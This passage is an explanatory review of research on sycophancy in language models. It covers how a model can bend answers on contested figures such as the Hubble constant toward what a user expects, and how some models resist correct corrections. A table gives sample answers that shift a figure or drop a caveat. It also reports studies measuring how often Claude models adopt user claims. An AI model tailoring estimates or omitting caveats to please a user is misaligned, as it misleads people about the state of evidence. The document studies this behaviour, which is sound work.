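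This is reassuring for settled findings, but a model has more room to fit its answer to the user when an estimate is contested. It could tell a sceptical user that climate sensitivity may be as low as 2 °C and a worried user that it may be as high as 5 °C. Both statements agree with the expert assessment, but each user would hear only one end of the range. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this.

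### How an answer can bend without becoming false

Suppose a model normally gives both 67 and 73 with their methods and says that nobody has established why they conflict. For a user who has said 73, that answer could bend in four ways:

| What changes | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The chosen figure moves | "For a rough calculation, use 73." |
| The range narrows around the user's value | "Several recent measurements fall between 71 and 75." |
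| The other position disappears | "The distance ladder gives about 73.5, and lensed quasars give 71.1." |
| The caveat disappears | "Most nearby measurements give about 73, and the CMB gives about 67." |

Every sentence in the table is defensible. The first sentence is sycophantic if the model would recommend 67 to a user who had said 67. The only thing missing from the last is that the results conflict.

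No published study seems to measure how far a contested figure moves towards the one a user expects. The nearest evidence on ranges is in *Hearsay or Fact?*, where some models gave five weighted estimates instead of one. For one version of Gemma, the spread of those estimates narrowed by 13.3% when the new fact was "learned" and widened by 7.6% when it was hearsay. So new information can change a model's stated uncertainty as well as its central estimate, but that test used a fact about a scene, not a value the user wanted to hear.

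Adas and colleagues observed that models explaining their answers on opinion topics often ignored opposing views, but they didn't count how often. Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. In the rest, it declined to give its own view, which could mean describing both sides. A user's identity can therefore affect whether a model commits to a position. However, abortion is a moral question rather than a scientific estimate, and the positions Claude took did not all match the user's.

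There is even less evidence on caveats. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tracks whether a user's belief turns a correct answer into an uncertain one, so it covers caveats that are added. For contested estimates, a tester would also need to count the caveats that disappear, which an accuracy score would miss. If 90% of answers to a neutral question mention the conflict between 67 and 73, but only 60% do when the user has said they expect 73, the 30-point drop measures the effect of the user's expectation.

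### When a model resists a correct correction

A model can also fail to change an answer when it should. If it answers that bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one and the user points to the 2016 recount, the model should accept the correction.

Shapira and colleagues found that models that adopted users' claims less often also adopted the same claims less often when they came from a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right.

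| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most claims from the reliable source, including correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from that source, although half the claims were false. The models had no way to know that, so the table doesn't show which had the better policy.

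Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They made models less likely to adopt claims from reliable sources as well as from users, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). When the researchers disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. After training on examples of resisting misleading users, these models also resisted users who were right.

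Developers' own measurements need the same care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5 in the company's own tests. That result is little evidence of how the model handles a user's preferred value for a disputed number. A more useful report would give both how often the model adopts an unsupported figure and how often it accepts a documented correction.
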